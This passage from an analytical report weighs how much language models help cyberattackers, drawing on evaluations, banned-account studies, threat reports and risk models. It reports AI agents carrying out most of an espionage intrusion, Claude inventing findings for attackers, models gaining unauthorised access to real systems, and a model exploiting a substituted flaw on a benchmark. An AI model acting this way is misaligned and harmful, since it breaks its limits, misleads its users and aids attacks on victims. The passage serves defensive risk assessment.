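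A larger vetted group includes more defenders but is also likely to include more attackers. If one vetted account in a thousand were stolen or belonged to a dishonest user, a programme with 5,000 accounts would give five attackers a more permissive model. A programme with 50 accounts would probably give it to none, but would leave out most defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that some security experts and open-source developers wanted every defender to have Mythos, and observes that Anthropic was in effect deciding alone who could use one of the most advanced cyber capabilities ever developed.

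### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Classifiers, monitoring and bans require the developer to control access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control, and users can often reverse refusal training easily. Developers can instead try to keep offensive cyber skills out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by 4 November.

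While training the model, Moonshot noticed that its ability to find and exploit flaws was rising steadily. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get its own code to run on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

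| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal took away 9.5 points of a 57-point gain over K3, or about a sixth. In other words, the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The scoring may hide some of the effect, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to about 43%. By any of these measures, the released model is still far better at writing exploits than K3 was.

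These results suggest that a developer can't easily separate offensive skill from general coding skill by deleting material about attacks. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why a program behaves as it does, and keep correcting its own mistakes, all of which ordinary programming tasks also teach.

The experiment only partly tested the idea, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the new model is K3 with much more training, so it still had whatever K3 had learned about attacks. A model trained from scratch without such material might have less of the skill. The filtering may also have missed relevant data.

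General coding scores don't fully predict exploit skill either. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored only about five points higher than K3 (61.2% against 55.95%), but its exploit score was 48 points higher despite the removal. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a developer that looked only at the coding scores could easily have missed the large change in offensive ability. Maier gives coding scores only for the released model, so it is also unclear how much the removal reduced coding skill.

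AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's figures, curbing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability put it below DeepSeek's open model instead of above it. An attacker who can already download DeepSeek's model therefore gains little from K3.1 Pro on this kind of task. That attacker also loses little from the change, which limits its benefit.

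### Four to seven months behind

Refusals, bans and vetting on a closed model matter less once people can download an equally capable one. AISI measured how long this takes by finding the closed models that performed about as well as each open-weight model and comparing release dates. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

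If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a closed model that is 4 to 7 months ahead of open-weight models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as they can. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, so with the same lag, an open-weight equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This fits the NCSC's expectation that open models will reach comparable ability during 2027.

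AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's results in the two institutes' tests are mixed. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. By then, the best closed models finished it in six or seven of ten attempts. They could also often complete full browser exploits, while K3 completed none. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's output, may explain K3's weakness at exploits. If so, the weakness did not last long, since K3.1 Pro did much better on Moonshot's test.

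A person whom a closed model refuses may switch to an open one instead of returning to a search engine. In that case, access controls withhold only the closed model's lead over the open one. On The Last Ones, the closed model succeeded in about seven attempts in ten, compared with one in ten for the open model. When an open model also reaches seven in ten, the controls will prevent almost nothing on networks like that one.

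Low prices may close part of the gap sooner. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that cheaper models can now overtake the leading ones when users give them more time. Six months earlier, he says, they got lost in long tasks.

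### Is the delay worth having?

Some people conclude that restricting access no longer helps much. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believe that nobody can now keep AI's offensive abilities out of malicious hands, and Lawfare agrees. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

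The opposing view is that a few months can be valuable even if the restriction eventually fails. AISI calls the lag preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes a related argument for opening models in stages, because a model too risky to release today may become less risky as defences adapt. Defenders can find many flaws in that time. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, a team of cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21.

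A flaw remains useful to attackers until someone writes a fix and the owners of affected machines install it. If the fix takes two months to write and a typical owner takes another three to install it, a seven-month lag is long enough, but four months is too short. Faster installation would let the same lag protect more owners. Publishing a fix can also draw attention to the flaw, and Moonshot's test shows how well open-weight models can exploit flaws that are already public. Owners who install updates late, or whose equipment no longer gets them, may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

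## Records of attackers using models

AI developers and security companies have published many accounts of criminals and spies using language models. These attackers had real motives and attacked real organisations, unlike the volunteers and agents in most tests. But the accounts rarely show what the attackers would have achieved without a model, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the models helped.

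### Where the evidence comes from

A developer can see a user's requests, the model's answers and, if the model works as an agent, the commands it runs, but identifying the user often takes outside information. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators linked people who were using ChatGPT to develop malware with Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. Some users reveal an operation themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the people behind one propaganda campaign had ChatGPT edit work reports that showed how they thought about their own security.

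A model developer may see someone produce working malware without learning whether they used it. Incident responders, the specialists companies call in after a break-in, know that an attack happened and can examine the affected machines, but they seldom see the attacker's conversations with a model. Google has both kinds of evidence. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on incident response by its subsidiary Mandiant, on Gemini, and on the company's own research.

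It is hard to tell from a finished program whether a model helped write it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, found an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented this. The evidence is stronger when investigators can describe the attacker's set-up. In a later case, Mandiant reported that the attacker had combined a coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and prepared playbooks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

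### A year of banned accounts

The largest public study of this kind is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by the Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques. They summarised the activity on each of the 832 accounts and matched it to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

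| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or getting round security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% |

Most of this use is preparation. Only 54 people used Claude to move through a network they had already entered. Others may have reached this stage but done it by hand, with ordinary tools or with another company's model.

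Attackers mostly wanted help with familiar methods. Anthropic contributed 11 months of data to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive capability. This evidence suggests that models had not made new kinds of attack common by early 2026. It doesn't show that uplift was small, because a technique familiar to professionals may be new to the person who asks for it.

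The most direct evidence about skill in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is the number of techniques each attacker used. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic infers that the number of techniques no longer reveals much about an attacker's skill, because a model can now do highly technical work for someone who couldn't do it alone.

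The small gap fits that explanation, but there are no figures from before language models to compare it with. The gap may have been small already, because beginners have long been able to use many techniques by downloading ready-made tools. The count also gives equal weight to techniques that worked and techniques that failed. Someone who broke into a bank and someone who only produced faulty programs could both be counted as using 16 techniques.

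### How far the risk score can be trusted

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. More than half of the accounts in the second half were medium risk, so at most about 6% were high or critical.

An account's score has three parts. Up to 35 points are for the threat the user poses, based on intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection and information about who they are. Up to 35 are for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for interfaces that can automate actions. The remaining 30 are for actual or potential impact.

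Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. Multiplying would give a zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and Anthropic wants to find such people before they attack anyone. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the accounts divided about evenly between the two halves, the 95% confidence interval for the 22.6-point increase would run from about 16 to 29 points. Better detection is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. But it could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, had become about two and a half times as high. That would be a large change for one year,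 though a company concentrating on its most dangerous users might have achieved part of it.

The types of activity changed much less than the ratings. Use of Claude for finding accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. The typical number of techniques per account stayed at 16. The ratings could move further partly because they depend on a cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of six points would have raised the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%.

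Scores may also have risen because Claude improved. Part of the score depends on what the model can do for the user, so the same request could score higher with a newer version. That increase would mean the model could help attackers more, but it wouldn't show that they were doing more damage.

The ranking of the 832 accounts barely changed when the researchers removed the user's own skill from the score, with a correlation of 0.96 between the old and new orders. This largely addresses the criticism that counting skill could make skilled attackers look as if they were getting more from AI.

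The study is therefore good evidence that the accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of the year looked more dangerous, but much weaker evidence that AI made any particular person more dangerous. It doesn't follow the same people over time, so more capable criminals may simply have started using Claude. Anthropic is fairly careful on this point in its summary, describing the results as "consistent with" AI raising the threat that attackers pose.

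### The espionage campaign of 2025

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers used the Claude Code agent against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

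People set the strategy and stepped in at a few important moments. Guru and colleagues report that the agent scouted the targets, exploited a weakness, used stolen credentials to move through a victim's systems and prepared data for removal. A person directed the final download. The agent also adapted to systems it had not been told to expect, which a fixed program would have struggled to do.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It gave the attackers passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to spend time checking its results, and Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

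Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else. Others complained that Anthropic had not published technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have used to look for the same intruders. The public evidence for the 80–90% figure comes almost entirely from Anthropic, though these objections don't show that the campaign didn't happen.

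Even if the figure is right, it measures the model's share of the work rather than uplift. If a model does 80% of the work, one person can in principle run five times as many operations, and at 90%, ten times as many. Checking false results would reduce that gain. The figure also depends on what counts as work, since ordinary scanning software has performed thousands of actions without supervision for decades. Measuring uplift would require a comparison with the same group using the same tools without Claude. A state-sponsored group probably had skilled people already, so the campaign is better evidence about speed and scale than about what a model can do for a novice.

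### One person, many victims

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several larger operations. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that served them. This one person got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, and built a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement.

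The largest thefts in the report involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems holding the records of tens of millions of passengers. An affiliate also broke into another software company and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in that operation.

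Google's investigators have found attacks at a similar pace. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a group of agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents handled technical problems on their own.

#### Could these people have done it alone?

Most published cases of attackers using models don't include what the attacker could do beforehand, so they aren't convincing evidence that the model gave the attacker a new ability.

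Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI closing the gap between amateurs and advanced attackers, but it doesn't show how skilled this person already was. A good programmer might have managed some of the same break-ins without AI, but more slowly. In another case, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations and ran agents that searched for unknown flaws around the clock. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but one of the two had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

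In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic says the operators may very often not have understood the systems they had entered. They gave the agent a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left the details to it. If that is right, the agents supplied knowledge of each system that the operators lacked. The operators already knew how to obtain stolen passwords and extort money from a company.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report contains perhaps the clearest claim that a criminal depended on a model. It describes a person who sold ransomware on criminal forums and appeared unable to write or repair its main components without Claude. This is a substantial gain in what the seller could make, but the gain to the seller's customers is less clear, because criminals could already buy or rent ransomware from more competent programmers.

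#### How autonomous the attacks were

In September 2026, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. It described one group with alleged links to China that had tried to design such a system with Gemini, without succeeding. Anthropic reported in the same month that some operations had run for hours or days with very little human supervision. The two findings are compatible, because people in Anthropic's cases still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

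By November, Google's assessment had become stronger. The new edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold," describes attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents.

A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Models can also cause harm without a malicious user. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and other developers' models have entered real systems during tests.

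### The missing comparison

In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, taking into account speed, scale and depth. Anthropic can observe only the harm attackers cause with AI, so it has to estimate what they would have done without it. When it says that a campaign would have needed a team of skilled operators a year earlier, it is giving an expert judgement that may well be right but that nobody has checked by measurement.

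Comparing an attacker's results before and after a ban could give a rough estimate of uplift, but the developer usually loses sight of the attacker after the ban, and the attacker may continue with another model. If the attacker broke into five companies a month with an account and one a month without it, the difference would be the estimate. Some attackers don't depend on an account of their own. The French-speaking hacktivist spent a month using access keys stolen from legitimate customers, and one ShinyHunters operator used a victim's key for about three weeks.

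Investigators can only study the attackers they catch, who may be unusually careless. Suppose 900 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and its developer detects and bans 90% of the careless ones and 30% of the careful ones. The developer would ban 810 careless attackers and 30 careful ones. Careful attackers would then make up 3.6% of its records, although they were 10% of the attackers using the model. Studies of banned accounts may therefore underestimate how much skilled attackers use models, including for the later stages of an attack.

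Each developer also sees only part of an attacker's work. OpenAI has noted that attackers increasingly seem to use several models. Google suspects that one espionage group has run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which would hide its requests from any commercial provider. In Anthropic's September cases, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos and Fable models, which have additional safeguards, so its records provide little evidence of what those models would add to an attacker's skill.

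Independent evidence can confirm some parts of a case but not others. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware. It notes that Microsoft published a report on the same method, under the name CaptiveCrunch, in July 2026. Microsoft's report makes it much more likely that the attacks happened as Anthropic describes. It does less to confirm how much of the work Claude did, because the evidence for that is mainly in Anthropic's own logs.

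The companies that publish these reports have conflicting interests in them. A dramatic case can make a developer's model look powerful and its investigators look effective, but it also shows that the company's safeguards failed. Google also promotes its own AI security product in the announcement of its November findings, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that journalists repeat claims by Anthropic that nobody can verify. That complaint is weaker for Anthropic's September report, which gives technical indicators for several of the operations, but outsiders still can't check the conversations behind them.

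### Attack volumes and losses

If models help attackers a great deal, the total number of attacks or the damage they cause should eventually rise. Verizon's annual breach study is one of the best places to look for this because its data come from police forces, insurers, law firms and forensic companies as well as Verizon's own investigators. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to a blogger's analysis, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026).

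Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches it studied. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. Verizon also says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The security company Rapid7 (2026) also found an increase in exploitation. It counted 71 serious flaws disclosed in 2024 that attackers had exploited, and 146 disclosed in 2025.

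These trends are consistent with models helping people write exploits, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. Organizations may have exposed more software to the internet, and investigators may have become better at confirming exploitation. The two companies also disagree about the most common way in. In 43.9% of the incidents that Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the attacker used a valid account that had no second log-in check, which usually takes little technical skill. The companies' findings probably differ because they see different victims.

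Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, but also that ransom payments were shrinking and many victims refused to pay. A model can help a criminal break into more companies without making those companies more willing to pay, so criminals' income is a poor measure of how much models help them. The number of attacks is also a poor measure, because better defences could hold it steady while attackers improved.

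IBM's figures suggest a larger effect. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, up 56% from the previous year, and that the average cost of a breach rose from $4.99 million to $6 million. The first figure is uncertain because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used a model. Other causes probably account for much of the higher cost, unless breaches involving AI had themselves become far more expensive. A 56% increase implies that the share of breaches involving AI rose from about 16% to 25%. For that nine-point rise to explain the whole increase of about $1 million, a breach involving AI would have to cost around $11 million more than one without it.

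A real effect could also be too small to notice in the totals. If attackers used AI in a quarter of breaches, and half of those would not have happened without it, AI would have raised the total by about 14%. That would mean thousands of additional victims, but ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide an increase of that size.

The timing of the data is an even bigger limitation. Verizon's 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so it predates most of the models and cases that now cause concern. If Verizon keeps its usual schedule, the next edition will cover incidents up to October 2026, still too early to show any effect of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

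## Turning test results into estimates of risk

Breach statistics arrive too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model, so the developer has to estimate the harm in advance, mostly from test scores. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles might lead to thousands of new break-ins or to none. The outcome depends on which part of an attack the puzzles represent, who would use the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

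To estimate risk, some researchers identify the stages of real attacks that take the most resources and test language models on those. Others build numerical models of the whole path from attacker to damage. Developers also describe levels of ability, called thresholds, at which their own rules require stronger safeguards.

### From real attacks to fifty challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff. They combined these with records of major incidents and chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These were phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting traffic between two parties, exploiting flaws unknown to the software's maker, and two common ways of attacking websites.

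Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the expensive phases of an attack. Ten offensive security experts at Google each studied two of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each phase, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

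| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack code | 9 | 36% |
| Scouting the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final goal | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the infected machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the malware | 2 | 3% |

The top two rows are fairly convincing because they recur across many attacks. The third depends heavily on SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation. The average cost of carrying out the final goal was $525,000 with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. All the experts worked for one company, and the 13 attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact, so the shares may be quite different for ordinary crime.

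Finally, the team gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges that tested the bottleneck skills. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, a testing company, and the model could issue up to 30 commands on each. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on writing malware, 11% on scouting and 6% on exploiting weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale.

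That conclusion no longer holds, and the order of the skills has changed too. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra was strong at exploiting flaws and weak at evasion. The two sets of tasks differ, but exploitation is clearly no longer the barrier it was for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash did relatively well at evasion because those tasks needed fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands. Later models make far fewer errors in such sequences, so evasion tasks no longer have that advantage.

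Evaluators therefore have to repeat a bottleneck analysis as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, which also needs regular updating.

### What removing a bottleneck is worth

Suppose a hypothetical attack has three stages, and the attacker has a 90%, 10% and 80% chance of completing them. The whole attack then succeeds 7.2% of the time. A model that makes the first stage certain to succeed increases this to 8%, while a second model that increases the chance of completing the second stage to 30% increases it to 21.6%. The second model therefore adds 18 times as much to the chance that the whole attack succeeds (14.4 percentage points against 0.8). Evaluators who tested the stages separately would see gains of 10 and 20 points, and might think the second model was only twice as dangerous.

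Raising the success rate at one stage from 90% to 100% multiplies the chance of completing the attack by 1.1, while raising it from 10% to 30% multiplies that chance by 3. If a later model raises the success rate at the second stage to 90%, the attack succeeds 65% of the time and the third stage becomes the weakest. Further progress on the second stage would then make very little difference.

Costs add up across the stages of an attack instead of multiplying. In the survey of Google's experts, preparing the attack code accounted for 36% of the cost on average. If AI made that stage free and changed nothing else, an attacker could mount about 1.6 times as many attacks for the same money. If scouting also became free, the attacker could mount about 2.2 times as many. That would be a serious increase, but the "cost collapse" that Rodriguez and colleagues warn of would require savings at most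 stages.

They planned to combine the savings into a single "cost differential score" for each model. The published results consist of success rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings, so in 2025 they had not yet turned test scores into cost figures.

### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

Murray and colleagues, in work led by the non-profit SaferAI, went further and estimated the harm itself. They built nine models, each covering one kind of attack, and multiplied four factors:

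expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the procedure. Researchers first estimate the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change at a given score. They then combine the answers into an estimate of the total. An invented example shows how the factors build on one another:

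| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $198 million | 3.96 |

No factor more than doubles, but the expected damage almost quadruples. The higher chance of success raises the total more than any other change here. If it had stayed at 2%, the expected damage would have been $99 million. In this case, a developer would learn more from testing whether the model doubles the success rate than from refining the estimate of damage per attack.

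This method works better for cyberattacks than for rarer dangers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce, although the company still uses them to set priorities. Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can check parts of the "without AI" column against incident records. They have much less data on the most destructive attacks, which are also rare.

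### Asking experts for the numbers

The estimates in the column with AI have to come from judgement, since nobody has measured how a benchmark score changes an attacker's chances. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this on a small scale. Its scenario, an attack by cybercriminals on a large corporation, had six components: the number of criminals, their attempts per year, three probabilities of success and the damage. The experts estimated only one of the three probabilities.

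They also assumed that the attacker could already use the model, either through a jailbreak or by having the weights. Their answers therefore describe uplift without safeguards rather than net uplift.

Murray and colleagues extended the method to the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks and the resulting harm. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts estimated how each factor would change with a model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench. The team also used language models as simulated experts. These cost almost nothing, so researchers can fill in hundreds of estimates. But they have learned from much the same text, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different careers.

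Human experts can differ enormously on questions like these, so the overall risk estimate depends on how researchers combine their answers. Suppose one expert puts an attacker's chance of success at 1% and another puts it at 25%. The ordinary average is 13%. The geometric mean is 5%, which is five times the lower estimate and one fifth of the higher. The choice of average alone changes the expected damage by a factor of 2.6.

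The SaferAI method uses a Monte Carlo simulation to keep the experts' uncertainty in the calculation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range the experts think plausible, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible totals.

That spread can be wide. Suppose the central estimate is $50 million and each of the four factors could plausibly be three times higher or lower. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total could be about nine times higher or lower, from $5.6 million to $450 million. If the errors all run in the same direction, for example because one set of experts is pessimistic about everything, the range is from $0.6 million to $4 billion. In the independent case, the average of the simulated totals would be about $120 million, well above the central estimate, because a few very high values pull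 it up. A policymaker who is given a single figure needs to know whether it is the central estimate or the average.

### Where the calculation can fail

A benchmark can stop being informative while models continue to become more dangerous. Mythos Preview has completed every task in Cybench, so a risk model that depends on Cybench scores can't give a higher estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Astra is far better than Mythos Preview at attacking networks. Murray and colleagues' method could use harder tests instead, but the experts would have to redo their judgements for each new test.

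Scores can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test in which agents turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Knowledge of published flaws can also help an attacker if the target's software is out of date. But an expert who took the score as evidence of skill with unfamiliar flaws would overestimate the risk.

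Multiplying the success rates of the stages assumes that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. But an attacker who is good at one stage tends to be good at others. If two stages each have an average success rate of 50% and are independent, 25% of attacks succeed. If half of the attackers have a 90% chance at both stages and the other half have a 10% chance at both, the averages are still 50%, but 41% of attacks succeed. Multiplying the averages would then underestimate the number of successful attacks by about two fifths.

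The larger factors, such as the number of attackers and their average success rate, also affect each other. Suppose 1,000 skilled criminals succeed in 10% of their attacks, and a model attracts 9,000 newcomers who succeed in 1% of theirs. If everyone attacks once, successes rise from 100 to 190. Multiplying the new total of 10,000 attackers by the old 10% success rate would wrongly predict 1,000.

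Attackers and defenders also change their behaviour. If one kind of attack becomes cheap, criminals will move to it from others, so estimating the harm from each kind separately can overstate the total increase. Defenders may respond by installing updates faster or closing off exposed systems. If AI doubles the attackers' success rate and better defences then halve it, annual damage returns to its earlier level, but attacks succeed at the higher rate until those defences are in place.

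These problems make the dollar totals unreliable as predictions, but comparisons between two options are more reliable. If researchers overestimate the number of attackers threefold, the expected damage will be three times too high with or without a given safeguard, so the error will not affect the estimated percentage reduction from the safeguard.

### What the thresholds require

Developers' own rules mostly describe a level of ability rather than giving such totals. OpenAI has two levels for cybersecurity. At the lower level, High, a model could help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to developing exploits for unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. At the higher level, Critical, it could carry out new attacks on hardened systems without human guidance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company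 must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The baseline, given in a footnote, is a world without generative AI.

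| Threshold | Kind of ability | When safeguards against misuse are required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help with advanced attacks | Before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomous attack on hardened targets | During development and before release |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help to attackers of any skill | Before external release |

None of the three thresholds is specifically about novices. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological and similar weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors", but its cyber threshold doesn't say who receives the uplift. A model could therefore cross it by turning many beginners into competent criminals or by making a few experts much faster. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't depend on the user's skill, because the model does the work. It is therefore easier to test, since an evaluator can run the model and see whether it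 succeeds, without recruiting volunteers or estimating what they could have done alone.

The drawback of that simplicity is that the Critical level includes no comparison with a baseline. A new model would still be rated Critical if every attacker could already download an equally capable one, even though it would add little uplift. Google DeepMind's wording includes a comparison but requires an estimate of expected harm, which involves all the difficulties that Murray and colleagues face.

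In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them as an ability to keep under investigation. The company nevertheless restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its offensive skill. Deciding case by case lets a company respond to a jump in ability that nobody had described in advance, but a published threshold makes it easier for outsiders to predict what the company will do and hold it to that.

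### How Google DeepMind applies its threshold

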